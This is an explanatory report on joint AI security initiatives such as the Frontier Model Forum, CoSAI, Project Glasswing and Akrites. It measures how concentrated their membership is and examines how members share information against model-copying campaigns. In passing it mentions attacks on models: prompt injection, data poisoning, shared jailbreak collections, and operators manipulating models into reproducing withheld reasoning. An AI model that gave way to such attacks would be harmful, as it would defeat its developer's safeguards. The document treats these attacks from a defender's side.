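# Who takes part in joint AI security initiatives, and what the membership shows about breadth and market power

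## Kinds of joint AI security initiative, and what joining one means

Since 2023, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and companies that depend on it have set up joint bodies and programmes to make AI systems and other software harder to attack. Some are associations with boards and fees. Others are grants, public letters, or offers by one company to let chosen organisations use a model it withholds from the public. The term "joint initiative" covers all of these and means any standing arrangement in which several organisations work together on AI security or safety, whatever its legal form.

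Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft appear repeatedly in these initiatives. They are frontier developers, meaning companies that train and run AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, though definitions of the frontier vary. In 2023 the four founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Its launch announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, counted only models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, only a company that had just moved into the lead would qualify. The association has since loosened its definition. Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, a general-purpose model counts if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can trail the leader by some months and still qualify.

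### Two tasks that share a name

"AI security" refers to two jobs. One is protecting AI models, and the agents that companies build on them, from attack or misuse. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a standards project for this kind of work. Its charter (CoSAI, 2024) lists typical attacks: stealing the model, corrupting its training data (data poisoning), or slipping hostile instructions into the text it reads (prompt injection).

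The other job is protecting ordinary software from attackers who use AI. Operating systems, browsers and banking systems have always contained flaws, and AI models have become very good at finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw could have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Defending against such attacks takes the usual security work of finding flaws, writing patches and getting people to install them, but at a much faster pace.

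Different people have to do the two jobs. Only those who train or run a model can secure its parameters, while a web server's maintainers are responsible for fixing its flaws.

AI safety in the wider sense covers serious harm from AI, whether or not anyone has broken into a system. Examples include a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon and a model that acts against the wishes of the people running it.

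Initiatives rarely keep these matters apart. CoSAI's charter excludes malware and phishing generation as questions of content safety, yet one of the project's three founding workstreams is a framework for defenders who face "the offensive cybersecurity capabilities of current and potential AI models". The Frontier Model Forum mixes even more, and *FMF Information Sharing* sets out the three categories of information that the Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to exchange. Two concern attacks on models: weaknesses such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and people who try to gain unauthorised access. The third is "capabilities of concern", which is broad enough to include chemical weapons, cyberattacks on other people's systems and models that act autonomously.

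### What each form asks of a participant

The Frontier Model Forum is an **industry association** that admits only companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The forum's *Membership* also requires applicants to publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing risk, and to show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. Members promise to take part in workshops and to fund the work for at least three years. In return, they receive what the other members share, and their representatives make up the board that oversees the association.

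CoSAI is an **open standards project with paid tiers**. Anyone can contribute to its technical work for free, but organisations must pay to get a vote. CoSAI's *Join Us* lists annual dues from $1,300 for a university or nonprofit trade association to $70,000 for a premier sponsor, the top tier. Other companies pay between $2,600 and $31,500, depending on their number of employees. Each sponsor may appoint one voting representative to the governing board, and all votes count equally. The project produces guidance and open-source tools, which sponsors don't have to use.

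In an **access programme**, one developer gives chosen organisations the use of a restricted model. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 further organisations. They received Mythos Preview and a total of up to $100 million in usage credits, and agreed to share what they learned with one another where they could. About 150 more organisations joined in June, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

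In October Anthropic moved the participants into the highest tier of a standing scheme. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an organisation in that tier may have up to 25 approved users and must attest to background checks and controls on its devices and networks. Anthropic reviews applications for the tier with the US government, and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

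**Pooled grant.** In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced $12.5 million from a group of AI and cloud companies for the security of open-source software. Two of the foundation's programmes manage the money and work with maintainers, the people who look after the code. A donor's obligation is to pay, and in return it gets public credit and, if the work succeeds, safer open-source code for its own products. Amazon Web Services put its new contribution at $2.5 million; the other donors gave no individual figures in the announcement.

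Signing an **open letter** requires the least of an organisation. When the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, an effort to repair flaws in widely used open-source software, in June 2026, the founding organisations published a letter titled "We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together." A signatory lends its name, gets some publicity, and risks only its reputation if it doesn't do what the letter says. The Akrites founders also promised engineers and money, but they did so as members of the initiative, not as signatories of the letter.

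A **government testing agreement** is between a developer and a public agency, so other companies have no part in it. The developer lets the agency examine a model, often before release, and receives the findings. The developer's duties are whatever the two sides have agreed. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing of frontier models, according to the Chinese-language news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). Some people planning an industry body for the same field doubt that the centre has the resources to do all the testing newer models need.

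**Planned self-regulatory body.** A self-regulatory body is an organisation through which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own firms. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September 2026 that it was working with other leading developers on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), who described a launch by early 2027, without government oversight.

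Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tentatively named their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They modeled it on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The similarity is partial, because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. The three companies had wanted federal oversight too. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026). A draft order then failed to win enough support inside the administration.

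Firms under the new body would follow common standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would use auditors certified by the body. The planners have not specified what would happen to a firm that broke the rules or decided who may join. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models will probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models exceed a capability threshold.

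### Member, partner, sponsor, signatory

A member of the Frontier Model Forum has met a capability requirement, a CoSAI sponsor has paid dues, a Glasswing partner has received a model, and a signatory has put its name to a text. Because joining means something different in each case, a combined count of participants would not measure any one thing.

The word "partner" means different things in different initiatives. When Meta joined CoSAI in February 2026, OASIS (2026), the standards consortium that hosts the project, called the company a "Premier Sponsor" and welcomed it to a community of more than 40 "partner organizations". In Project Glasswing, a partner is an organisation to which Anthropic has granted access. Sponsors of the same project can also have different rights. Under the OASIS membership agreement, a sponsor that has not signed a licence agreement for contributions is still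 recognised as a sponsor but cannot sit on the governing board.

Some members are themselves groups. MOSAIC, a coalition that tries to reconcile competing guidance on AI security, has eight charter members, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). They include the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and CoSAI, which itself has dozens of member organisations. Counting CoSAI as one member leaves out its member companies, but counting each of those companies as a member of MOSAIC would credit them with work they may not have taken part in.

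Corporate ownership also complicates counting participants. The seven donors named on the Linux Foundation's March grant belong to five corporate groups, because Google and Google DeepMind have the same parent and Microsoft owns GitHub. Three months later, the foundation listed "Microsoft and GitHub" as one entry among the founders of Akrites.

Membership can be counted in seats, where a seat is one organisation's place in one initiative. An organisation in four initiatives holds four seats. Counting seats shows where an organisation is present, but not how much its presence matters.

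### Breadth, concentration and decision rights

Breadth means how many organisations take part and how many kinds there are. A group of forty that includes hospitals, banks, universities and volunteer maintainers is broader than a group of forty software companies.

Concentration is the extent to which a few organisations hold the seats or the power to decide. Suppose five initiatives have ten seats each, four companies sit in all five, and a different organisation fills each remaining seat. Membership looks broad because 34 organisations take part, but the four companies, about 12 percent of the participants, hold 20 of the 50 seats, or 40 percent.

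Decision rights are the power to vote, set the agenda, approve documents or admit members. An organisation can be listed as a member without having them, so they can be far more concentrated than membership. In a coalition of 100 members, for example, the three founders might fill a board that picks the topics, approves the documents and decides who may join, while the other 97 members may attend meetings, comment on drafts and display the coalition's logo. Each founder would be one percent of the membership but have a third of the votes, so any two founders could carry a decision that the other 98 members opposed.

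If the founders chose which drafts reached the ballot, letting all 100 members vote on finished documents would change less than it seems to. Letting them elect the board every year would change more, because 51 members could then replace it.

CoSAI works under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), which allow a governing board to approve a specification with as few as two sponsors seated. Anyone may contribute, but only sponsors and a small number of expert representatives vote on the board. CoSAI has many more than two sponsors, so the minimum does not show how many organisations vote there in practice.

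### Three readings of the pattern

The same names recur across these initiatives, and people draw three different conclusions from this. The first is that frontier developers are in most initiatives because the work cannot go on without them. They run the models that others attack, and they are the first to learn what a new model can do to other people's software. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it wrote that "no one organization can solve these cybersecurity problems alone", and listed frontier developers first among those with an essential part to play.

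Others see these initiatives as a way for a few companies to gain control. A company with a seat in most of them can influence who gets the strongest tools and shape rules that its competitors must then meet. Drawing on the record of financial regulation, Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulatory bodies can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

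The third conclusion is that openness is the remedy. Its supporters want open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and tools that anyone can inspect, so that defenders can protect themselves without any company's permission. At the launch of Akrites, David Reber, chief security officer of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that transparency and open collaboration had kept infrastructure safe for decades. Mehran Farimani, head of the security company RapidFort, warned against splitting up the open-source world "behind proprietary walls".

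## Which organisations take part, counted across initiatives

All three readings start from the observation that the same names recur. Between 2023 and 2026, five joint initiatives published founding lists with a total of 53 seats, filled by 28 organisations. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are on all five lists, and OpenAI and Amazon are on four each. These five companies hold 23 of the 53 seats, or 43 percent.

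That percentage depends heavily on which initiatives the count includes. Adding one more, a large alliance launched in July 2026, lowers it to 27 percent.

### The five founding lists

Founding lists are dated and come from the organisers themselves, but they leave out everyone who joined later. Current memberships are harder to count because some initiatives publish only a round total.

The earliest list is also the shortest, with four companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced the Frontier Model Forum in a statement on Google's blog. The Forum's *Publications* dates the launch to 26 July 2023.

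CoSAI followed on 18 July 2024. In *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, Google security executives Adkins and Venables (2024) write that Google had spent about a year putting the coalition together. They name 14 founders: Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, PayPal and Wiz.

The Linux Foundation announced its security grants on 17 March 2026. When subsidiaries are counted with their parent companies, the seven named donors come to five: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

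Three weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with 12 named partners, including itself. Five of the others, Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had also helped found CoSAI. The remaining six were Apple, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Palo Alto Networks.

Akrites, the effort to repair open-source software, has the longest of the five lists. The Linux Foundation announced it on 25 June 2026 with 19 founding names. These include both IBM and Red Hat, which IBM owns, so the two are counted as one in the table below, for a total of 18.

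A subsidiary counts as part of the company that owned it on the date of the list. Wiz, a cloud security company, therefore counts as a separate member in 2024, although Google has since bought it.

| Organisation | Forum, July 2023 | CoSAI, July 2024 | Grants, March 2026 | Glasswing, April 2026 | Akrites, June 2026 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
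| Microsoft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Amazon | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 4 |
| Cisco | – | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| NVIDIA | – | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Chainguard | – | 1 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| IBM | – | 1 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| JPMorganChase | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 organisations with one seat each | – | 5 | – | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| **Total** | **4** | **14** | **5** | **12** | **18** | **53** |

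Five of the 18 organisations with a single seat are in CoSAI: Cohere, GenLab, Intel, PayPal and Wiz. Another five are in Glasswing: Apple, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and Palo Alto Networks. The remaining eight are in Akrites: Citi, Endor Labs, Ericsson, RapidFort, the Rust Foundation, Sonatype, Vodafone and Zscaler.

New organisations kept joining, but mostly alongside earlier participants. CoSAI brought in ten organisations that had not been in the Forum. The grants brought in no new organisations, Glasswing brought in six and Akrites eight. The founders of Akrites included nine of the 14 organisations that had founded CoSAI two years earlier, and seven of the 12 Glasswing partners.

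Some of the same people also appear in more than one initiative. Heather Adkins, who co-wrote the CoSAI announcement, also gave Google's statement at the launch of Akrites. Mark Russinovich, a senior technology executive at Microsoft, spoke for the company on both the grants and Akrites.

One company's seats in two initiatives can belong to departments that do different work. Anthropic's representative in the Frontier Model Forum is its head of global affairs, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), while a deputy chief information security officer spoke for the company at Akrites. Meta's representative in the Forum is a director of AI policy and governance.

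### From seats to an effective number

In a headcount of 28, Vodafone, with one seat, counts the same as Google, with five. The effective number of participants accounts for this difference. It is the number of organisations that would produce the same concentration if they all held equal numbers of seats.

The calculation starts from each organisation's share of the seats. Google's is 5 out of 53, or 9.4 percent, and Vodafone's is 1 out of 53, or 1.9 percent. Squaring the shares before adding them gives the larger holders more weight. Because every share has the same denominator, it is simplest to square the seats first:

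3 × 5² + 2 × 4² + 2 × 3² + 3 × 2² + 18 × 1² = 75 + 32 + 18 + 12 + 18 = 155

Dividing 155 by 53², which is 2,809, gives 0.055. One divided by 0.055 is about 18, the effective number.

If two seats are drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, the chance that the same organisation holds both is 5.5 percent, or about one in 18. The chance would be about the same if 18 organisations held equal numbers of seats.

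Given the sizes of the lists, the effective number could have been between just under 15 and 53, and the actual figure of 18 is much nearer the low end. If no organisation had appeared twice, there would have been 53 participants and an effective number of 53. If everyone on a shorter list had also been on every longer one, there would have been only the 18 participants on the longest list, and an effective number of just under 15.

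Competition authorities also sum squared shares to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but they use shares of sales in a market, so the two figures cannot be compared. A monopolist can have all the sales in a market, whereas an organisation can have at most one seat in each of these five initiatives, so its share cannot exceed 5 out of 53. Firms also gain market share only when others lose it, but an initiative can add a member without removing anyone. An effective number of 18 therefore looks reassuringly broad partly because of these seat rules, and it does not measure how much competition there is to sell AI models.

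### How much the choice of lists matters

The next table repeats the count with other sets of lists. The share always refers to the same five companies: Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon.

| Lists in the count | Seats | Organisations | Share of the five companies | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five founding lists | 53 | 28 | 43% | 18 |
| Plus Amazon and Meta as later joiners | 56 | 29 | 43% | 19 |
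| Without Glasswing | 41 | 23 | 46% | 16 |
| Without the Forum and the grants | 44 | 28 | 32% | 22 |
| Plus MOSAIC | 61 | 36 | 38% | 23 |
| Plus the Open Secure AI Alliance at launch | 89 | 57 | 27% | 36 |
| Plus the same alliance on its longer roster | 173 | 134 | 15% | 89 |

**Later joiners.** Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, in the first expansion it announced. The Forum's list of publications runs to July 2026 and records no other new member. Meta also joined CoSAI in February 2026. These changes add three seats, one for Amazon and two for Meta. Amazon then has five seats, as many as each of the three leaders, and the five companies' share stays at 43 percent.

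This leaves out most of CoSAI's growth. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) reported more than 45 partner organisations on its first anniversary. Seven months later, OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) put the figure at more than 40. The lower number may reflect departures or looser rounding.

If CoSAI now had exactly 40 partners, including all 14 founders and Meta, and the other 25 held no seat elsewhere, the total would rise to 81 seats, the five companies' share would fall to 30 percent and the effective number would be 34. Both assumptions are rough. Zscaler, for example, has joined CoSAI and is also in Akrites, and some founders may have left CoSAI. Intel was a premier sponsor at the launch, as Curran reported for the news site MeriTalk, but OASIS Open did not include it among the premier sponsors in 2026.

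Removing Project Glasswing takes away 12 seats, five of them held by organisations that are in none of the other initiatives. The five companies' share rises slightly, to 46 percent. OpenAI benefits most, because Glasswing is the only one of the five initiatives it is not in. It draws level with Google, Microsoft and Anthropic at four seats each.

OpenAI's absence from Glasswing is unsurprising, because Glasswing gives access to a competitor's model. OpenAI runs its own programme, Patch the Planet, which uses its models to help open-source maintainers fix flaws. A count that included one developer's programme but not the other's would favour the first developer.

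The roughly 190 participants that Anthropic has not named create a much bigger uncertainty. If they all had seats and none belonged to another initiative, the five companies would hold less than 10 percent of all seats. This is an extreme case, since some of the unnamed participants probably do belong to other initiatives, but it shows how much the 43 percent figure depends on counting only organisations named in announcements.

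The Forum and the grants have the two short lists, and the five companies hold all nine seats on them. Without these lists, the five companies' share of seats falls to 32 percent.

The order of the companies also changes when only the three larger initiatives are counted. Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA then have three seats each, and OpenAI has two. The entire lead that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have over Cisco and NVIDIA across all the initiatives comes from one group for frontier developers and one round of donations.

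According to the Center for Internet Security, the MOSAIC coalition has eight charter members, including the Cloud Security Alliance and two projects of the OWASP software security community. None of the 28 organisations is among them. Adding the eight lowers the five companies' share to 38 percent, although all five take part indirectly through CoSAI.

Adding the **Open Secure AI Alliance** makes the largest difference. NVIDIA and other companies launched it on 27 July 2026 to build and share open security tools for software and AI agents. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports 37 inaugural partners, and *Organizations Pledge Cooperation in Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sutherland, 2026) names all 37. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon are not among them.

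Counting Red Hat as part of IBM, the alliance adds 36 seats, of which seven go to organisations already in the count and 29 to new ones. Microsoft is the only one of the five companies to gain a seat, so the five together hold 24 of the 89 seats, or 27 percent. The effective number almost doubles, to 36.

The alliance then grew so quickly that its founding membership became hard to establish. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) described roughly two dozen founding members and more than 120 organisations a week later. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists 122 names and calls them all inaugural partners, including companies that joined after the launch. The list of 37 names is the better record of the founders, because two publications agree on the number and one gives all the names.

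Counting GitHub and Red Hat with their parent companies reduces the 122 names to 120. On this roster, the five companies' share falls to 15 percent and the effective number of organisations rises to 89.

All these versions give a long list more influence than a short one. Akrites contributes 18 seats to the original total and the Forum only four. An alternative is to give each initiative one point and divide it equally among its participants, so that a seat in the Forum is worth a quarter of a point and a seat in Akrites an eighteenth. On the five founding lists, this raises the five companies' share from 43 to 59 percent, because they fill both short lists. Adding the alliance at launch then reduces their share to 50 percent, compared with 27 percent when every seat counts equally. Choosing between the methods requires a judgement about whether an agreement among four developers matters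 as much as a repair effort with 18 founders.

The percentages therefore change easily, but the ranking at the top is much more stable. No other organisation has more seats than Google, Microsoft or Anthropic in any version in the table, though another company ties in several versions. The long lists reduce the leaders' share by adding organisations that appear once, but they include no rival group that appears as often as the leaders.

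### Members of both camps

The alliance shares too many members with the initiatives that include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for them to be seen as separate camps. Seven of the 28 organisations were also among the alliance's founders: Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cisco, IBM, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation.

Microsoft is the only organisation on all six founding lists. It helped start the Forum in 2023 and has given the alliance MDASH, a system that coordinates several AI agents to find software flaws and prove that attackers could exploit them.

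NVIDIA, the company most closely identified with the alliance, was also a founder of CoSAI and Akrites and a launch partner in Glasswing. It is missing from only two of the five original lists, the Forum's and the grants'.

Cisco has the same memberships as NVIDIA. Omar Santos, a Cisco engineer, co-chairs CoSAI's governing board, and Cisco helped draft the alliance's first proposal, a scheme for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents.

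Amazon joined the alliance later, on 4 August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, and brought an open-source toolkit for building agents and an open-source language for setting limits on what they may do. Amazon and Microsoft are now the only Forum members that have joined the alliance in their own names. Meta, which has seats in the Forum and CoSAI, is on neither of the alliance's rosters.

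SiliconANGLE reported on 4 August that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had not joined the alliance. But the longer roster includes Wiz, which Google finished buying on 11 March (Google, 2026), more than four months before the alliance began. The last row of the table counts this as an indirect seat for Google, under the same rule that merges GitHub with Microsoft. Wiz has kept its own brand, so its presence need not mean that Google's leadership supports the alliance, but a Google subsidiary is contributing to the alliance's tools, including Atlas, a research system that looks for security flaws in code. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such link on the roster.

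The initiatives also share a host, the Linux Foundation. It runs both Akrites and the March grants, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, describes the alliance as a Linux Foundation project too. According to NVIDIA's launch announcement, the alliance builds on Akrites, which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found a month earlier. These three companies have not joined the alliance itself.

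### Which kinds of organisation recur

Cloud companies hold more seats than any other type of organisation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have 14 of the 53. They develop AI models and also run the data centres where other companies use AI models. For example, Glasswing participants could access Anthropic's restricted model through any of the three companies' cloud services. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose main business is their models, hold nine seats between them.

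Security vendors are the most numerous type, with eight of the 28 organisations, but they have only nine seats. Chainguard has two, and the other seven, such as CrowdStrike in Glasswing and Sonatype in Akrites, have one each. Almost every large initiative includes security vendors, but rarely the same ones. Cisco makes networking equipment but also sells security products, and counting it as a security vendor would raise the group's total to 12 seats.

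Three chipmakers hold five seats. NVIDIA has three of them, and Intel and Broadcom one each.

JPMorganChase is the only financial institution with more than one seat. Citi and PayPal have one each. The count slightly understates Citi's involvement because it excludes Citi's support for Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation fund that helps manage the March grants and gave Akrites its first funding. That support does not count as a seat because Citi was not one of the seven March donors.

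The alliance changes the mix of organisations mainly by adding smaller model developers. Outside the leading five, Cohere was the only company on the five original lists known mainly for its own models. The alliance's founders included Nous Research, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab and SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. Mistral and Cohere are on the alliance's longer roster.

It added far fewer financial companies. Capital One was the only bank among the 37 founders, and the payments company Visa joined in August. SiliconANGLE also reported that the asset manager BlackRock was a member, but NVIDIA's list of 122 names does not include it.

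## The case that frontier developers must be in the room

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI keep appearing in joint initiatives, and the most favourable explanation is that the work needs them. A company that trains and runs a leading model has information and controls that nobody else has. Without that company, an initiative would have to guess how attackers use the model and could not change the model itself.

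### What only a developer can see or do

Each developer can see how people misuse its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude, in order to train their own models on its answers. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which need not look suspicious for any one customer. Someone had to compare the accounts from inside the service to see that they belonged together.

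A developer is also the first to learn what a new model can do. When it restricts access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, outsiders may wait months to find out for themselves. Until then, other developers whose models will soon reach the same level don't know which safeguards they will need, and software maintainers don't know how many reports of flaws they are about to receive.

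Developers also control the remedy. An outside researcher can find a jailbreak, but only the company that runs the model can retrain it, add a filter or close the accounts of people who abuse it.

Finally, developers can give defenders access to their models, and only they can do so for models they are withholding. They can also give defenders money, but this is a weaker reason to include them than the others, since banks, chipmakers and governments have plenty of it too.

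All this makes a good case that defenders must be able to reach each developer, but it does not explain why several developers should belong to the same body. A public agency or a nonprofit could stay in contact with each company separately. The case for joint membership depends on what rivals can do together that they could not do through separate contacts. Two initiatives, the Frontier Model Forum and Akrites, have published enough about their methods to test that case.

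### How the Forum's members share information

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business associations. It says it does not lobby. Its executive director is Chris Meserole. Its members fund it through fees, but its membership criteria do not list the amount. The members also make up its board, so the companies that supply the information fund and oversee the body that handles it.

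The members' voluntary agreement of March 2025 covers weaknesses in models, threats to them and capabilities of concern. A member might warn others of a threat by sharing a suspected attacker's identity, the route the attacker took, or technical traces that would help them recognise the same attacker.

Suppose one member finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The agreement covers the prompt because it exposes a weakness. The other members can try it on their own models and, if it works, train against it before their users discover it. Companies working alone would each have to find the weakness themselves, perhaps after someone had exploited it.

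The Frontier Model Forum explained the limits of the arrangement in its issue brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. So far only the Forum's six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have taken part. They may use what they receive for nine safety or security purposes, such as writing a test for a weakness, improving a system that detects attackers, or generating training data that closes a known gap in their own model's safeguards. The brief doesn't explain how the Forum would find out if a member used the information for something else.

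Most of what members exchange is technical, but some of it concerns individual users. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*, the shared material may include online identifiers, users' prompts, the model's answers and the times of suspected misuse. Members must keep this data confidential and use it only for safety and security. Still, if a person types something suspicious into one company's chatbot, five of its competitors could receive the prompt. That is a real loss of privacy, though such detail would also let one company recognise an attacker whom another has already encountered.

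The brief gives two reasons for keeping the exchange narrow. First, companies share candidly only if they trust that doing so won't lead to a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. Second, if the rules let in too much information, important warnings get lost among trivial ones. The Frontier Model Forum also separates information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of a specific event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum argues that companies would share less if sharing triggered a duty to report.

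That is a reasonable argument for keeping regulators out of the channel. But excluding them also means that members choose what to share, and nobody outside can check whether they held something back.

There is little public evidence of results. In a progress report of 16 February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said it had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as some questions about biology. In May it called the first year's results "promising" and said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

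Neither publication gives the number of items shared, names a weakness that a member fixed because of a warning, or describes an attack that the exchange stopped. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a working jailbreak would spread it. But an attacker would learn very little from the number of warnings or the usual time between a warning and a fix. Without such figures, outsiders can only rely on the members' word that the mechanism works.

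The exchange is also still smaller than its founders described. They gave the Frontier Model Forum a mandate to share information among companies, governments and other interested parties. In February the Forum planned a trial with frontier companies outside its membership. In May it was still working on that and exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

### Using the channel against model copying

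The most specific account of the channel in use is a press report. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation".

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when a competitor collects the outputs in violation of the developer's terms of service, as Anthropic accused the three Chinese laboratories of doing.

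In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave a reason why rivals would need to pool what they know about distillation campaigns. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), found that Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers and platforms so that no single one would detect the campaign. When a provider blocks one route, the software automatically switches to another.

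No task gives a better reason for putting several rivals in one body than stopping a campaign spread across them. A campaign might send a fifth of its requests to each of five developers. Each would see some unremarkable accounts, and the full pattern would show up only in their combined data. If one developer worked out that its accounts shared a payment method and a style of prompt, it could close them, but the traffic would move to the other four. Each company has to act on its own part of the campaign, so the first developer would need to pass those details on for the others to search for the same signs and close their accounts at the same time.

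The advisory also helps explain why Amazon and Microsoft belong there. Some of the harvesting goes through cloud providers that host other companies' models, so those providers hold part of the evidence. But the agencies name Grok among the targets, along with Claude, GPT and Gemini. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, is not a Forum member, so an exchange limited to members leaves out one of the targeted developers.

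Pooling isn't always necessary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, reported that the company had found and disrupted a campaign on its own service. The operators had manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their protected reasoning, which the company withholds from users. The earliest activity OpenAI observed dated from the first week of July.

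Government agencies can also identify activity that spans several developers. The NSA, CISA and FBI described activity by six Chinese companies against four families of US models, which no single developer could have seen in full in its own logs. But their advisory came out nearly two years after the earliest campaigns it describes, so a private warning would be more useful to a company that needs to close accounts this week.

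Stopping these campaigns protects the members' products as well as the public. Anthropic says that its systems are meant to stop people from using Claude to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that a copied model is unlikely to keep those protections. This is plausible, since copying a model from its answers does not copy a filter that runs alongside it. But Anthropic also points out that copying gives a competitor powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. The members would therefore have a commercial reason to stop it even if every copy were harmless.

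Both motives lead to the same conduct, so the cooperation is weak evidence of which one matters more. A member that shares a jailbreak makes a rival's product safer and gets much less direct benefit itself. A record of how often members do this would therefore be better evidence of public spirit than a joint effort against copying. Such an effort also raises the question of how far competition law allows rivals to cooperate.

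The Forum's publications don't make clear whether it considers copying part of its remit. Fraudulent accounts arguably fit its definition of a threat, which includes unauthorised access. But distillation isn't mentioned in the February progress report or in the May brief, which came out five weeks after the Bloomberg story.

### How Akrites handles a flaw

Akrites deals with ordinary software, where too few people can repair flaws. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that companies depend on, and AI has made it far easier to send them bug reports. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the problem changed. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool cURL, stopped paying rewards for bug reports because the project was receiving so many worthless AI-written ones. In the spring, after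 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected users stronger models, maintainers began to receive large numbers of correct reports.

Correct reports take more work to handle, because someone has to fix the flaws they describe. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the private security mailing list for its kernel "almost entirely unmanageable", because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. The OpenSSL team, whose software encrypts a lot of internet traffic, told Poireault in August that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70.

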